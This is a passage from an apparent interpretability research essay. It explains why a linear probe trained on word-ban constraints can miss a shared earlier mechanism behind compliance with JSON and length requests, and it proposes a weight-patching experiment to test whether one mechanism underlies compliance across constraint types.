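Training on word bans might double both signals by strengthening an early component that feeds them. The model would then obey the request for JSON without having been trained on such requests. But a probe trained on word bans measures only the activation along *u₁*. On prompts that ask for JSON, that activation is zero whether or not the model obeys, so the probe's AUROC is 0.5 both before and after training. The probe would miss the shared component because it lies earlier in the network than the signals the probe measures.

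Probe transfer and behavioural transfer therefore measure different things. A probe tests whether successes differ from failures in the same way for two constraints, without changing the model, while a training experiment tests whether changing the weights for one constraint helps with another. The two sets of results so far also come from different models.

Researchers could connect the two by training a model on every category of constraint except keywords, then copying the changed components into the original model one at a time, as *Weight Patching* does with base and tuned models. If the same few components raised compliance with length limits, JSON requests and the held-out keyword constraints without making the answers worse, the model would have a shared mechanism for complying. If each component helped with only one kind of constraint, the broad improvement would be the sum of many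 separate ones.
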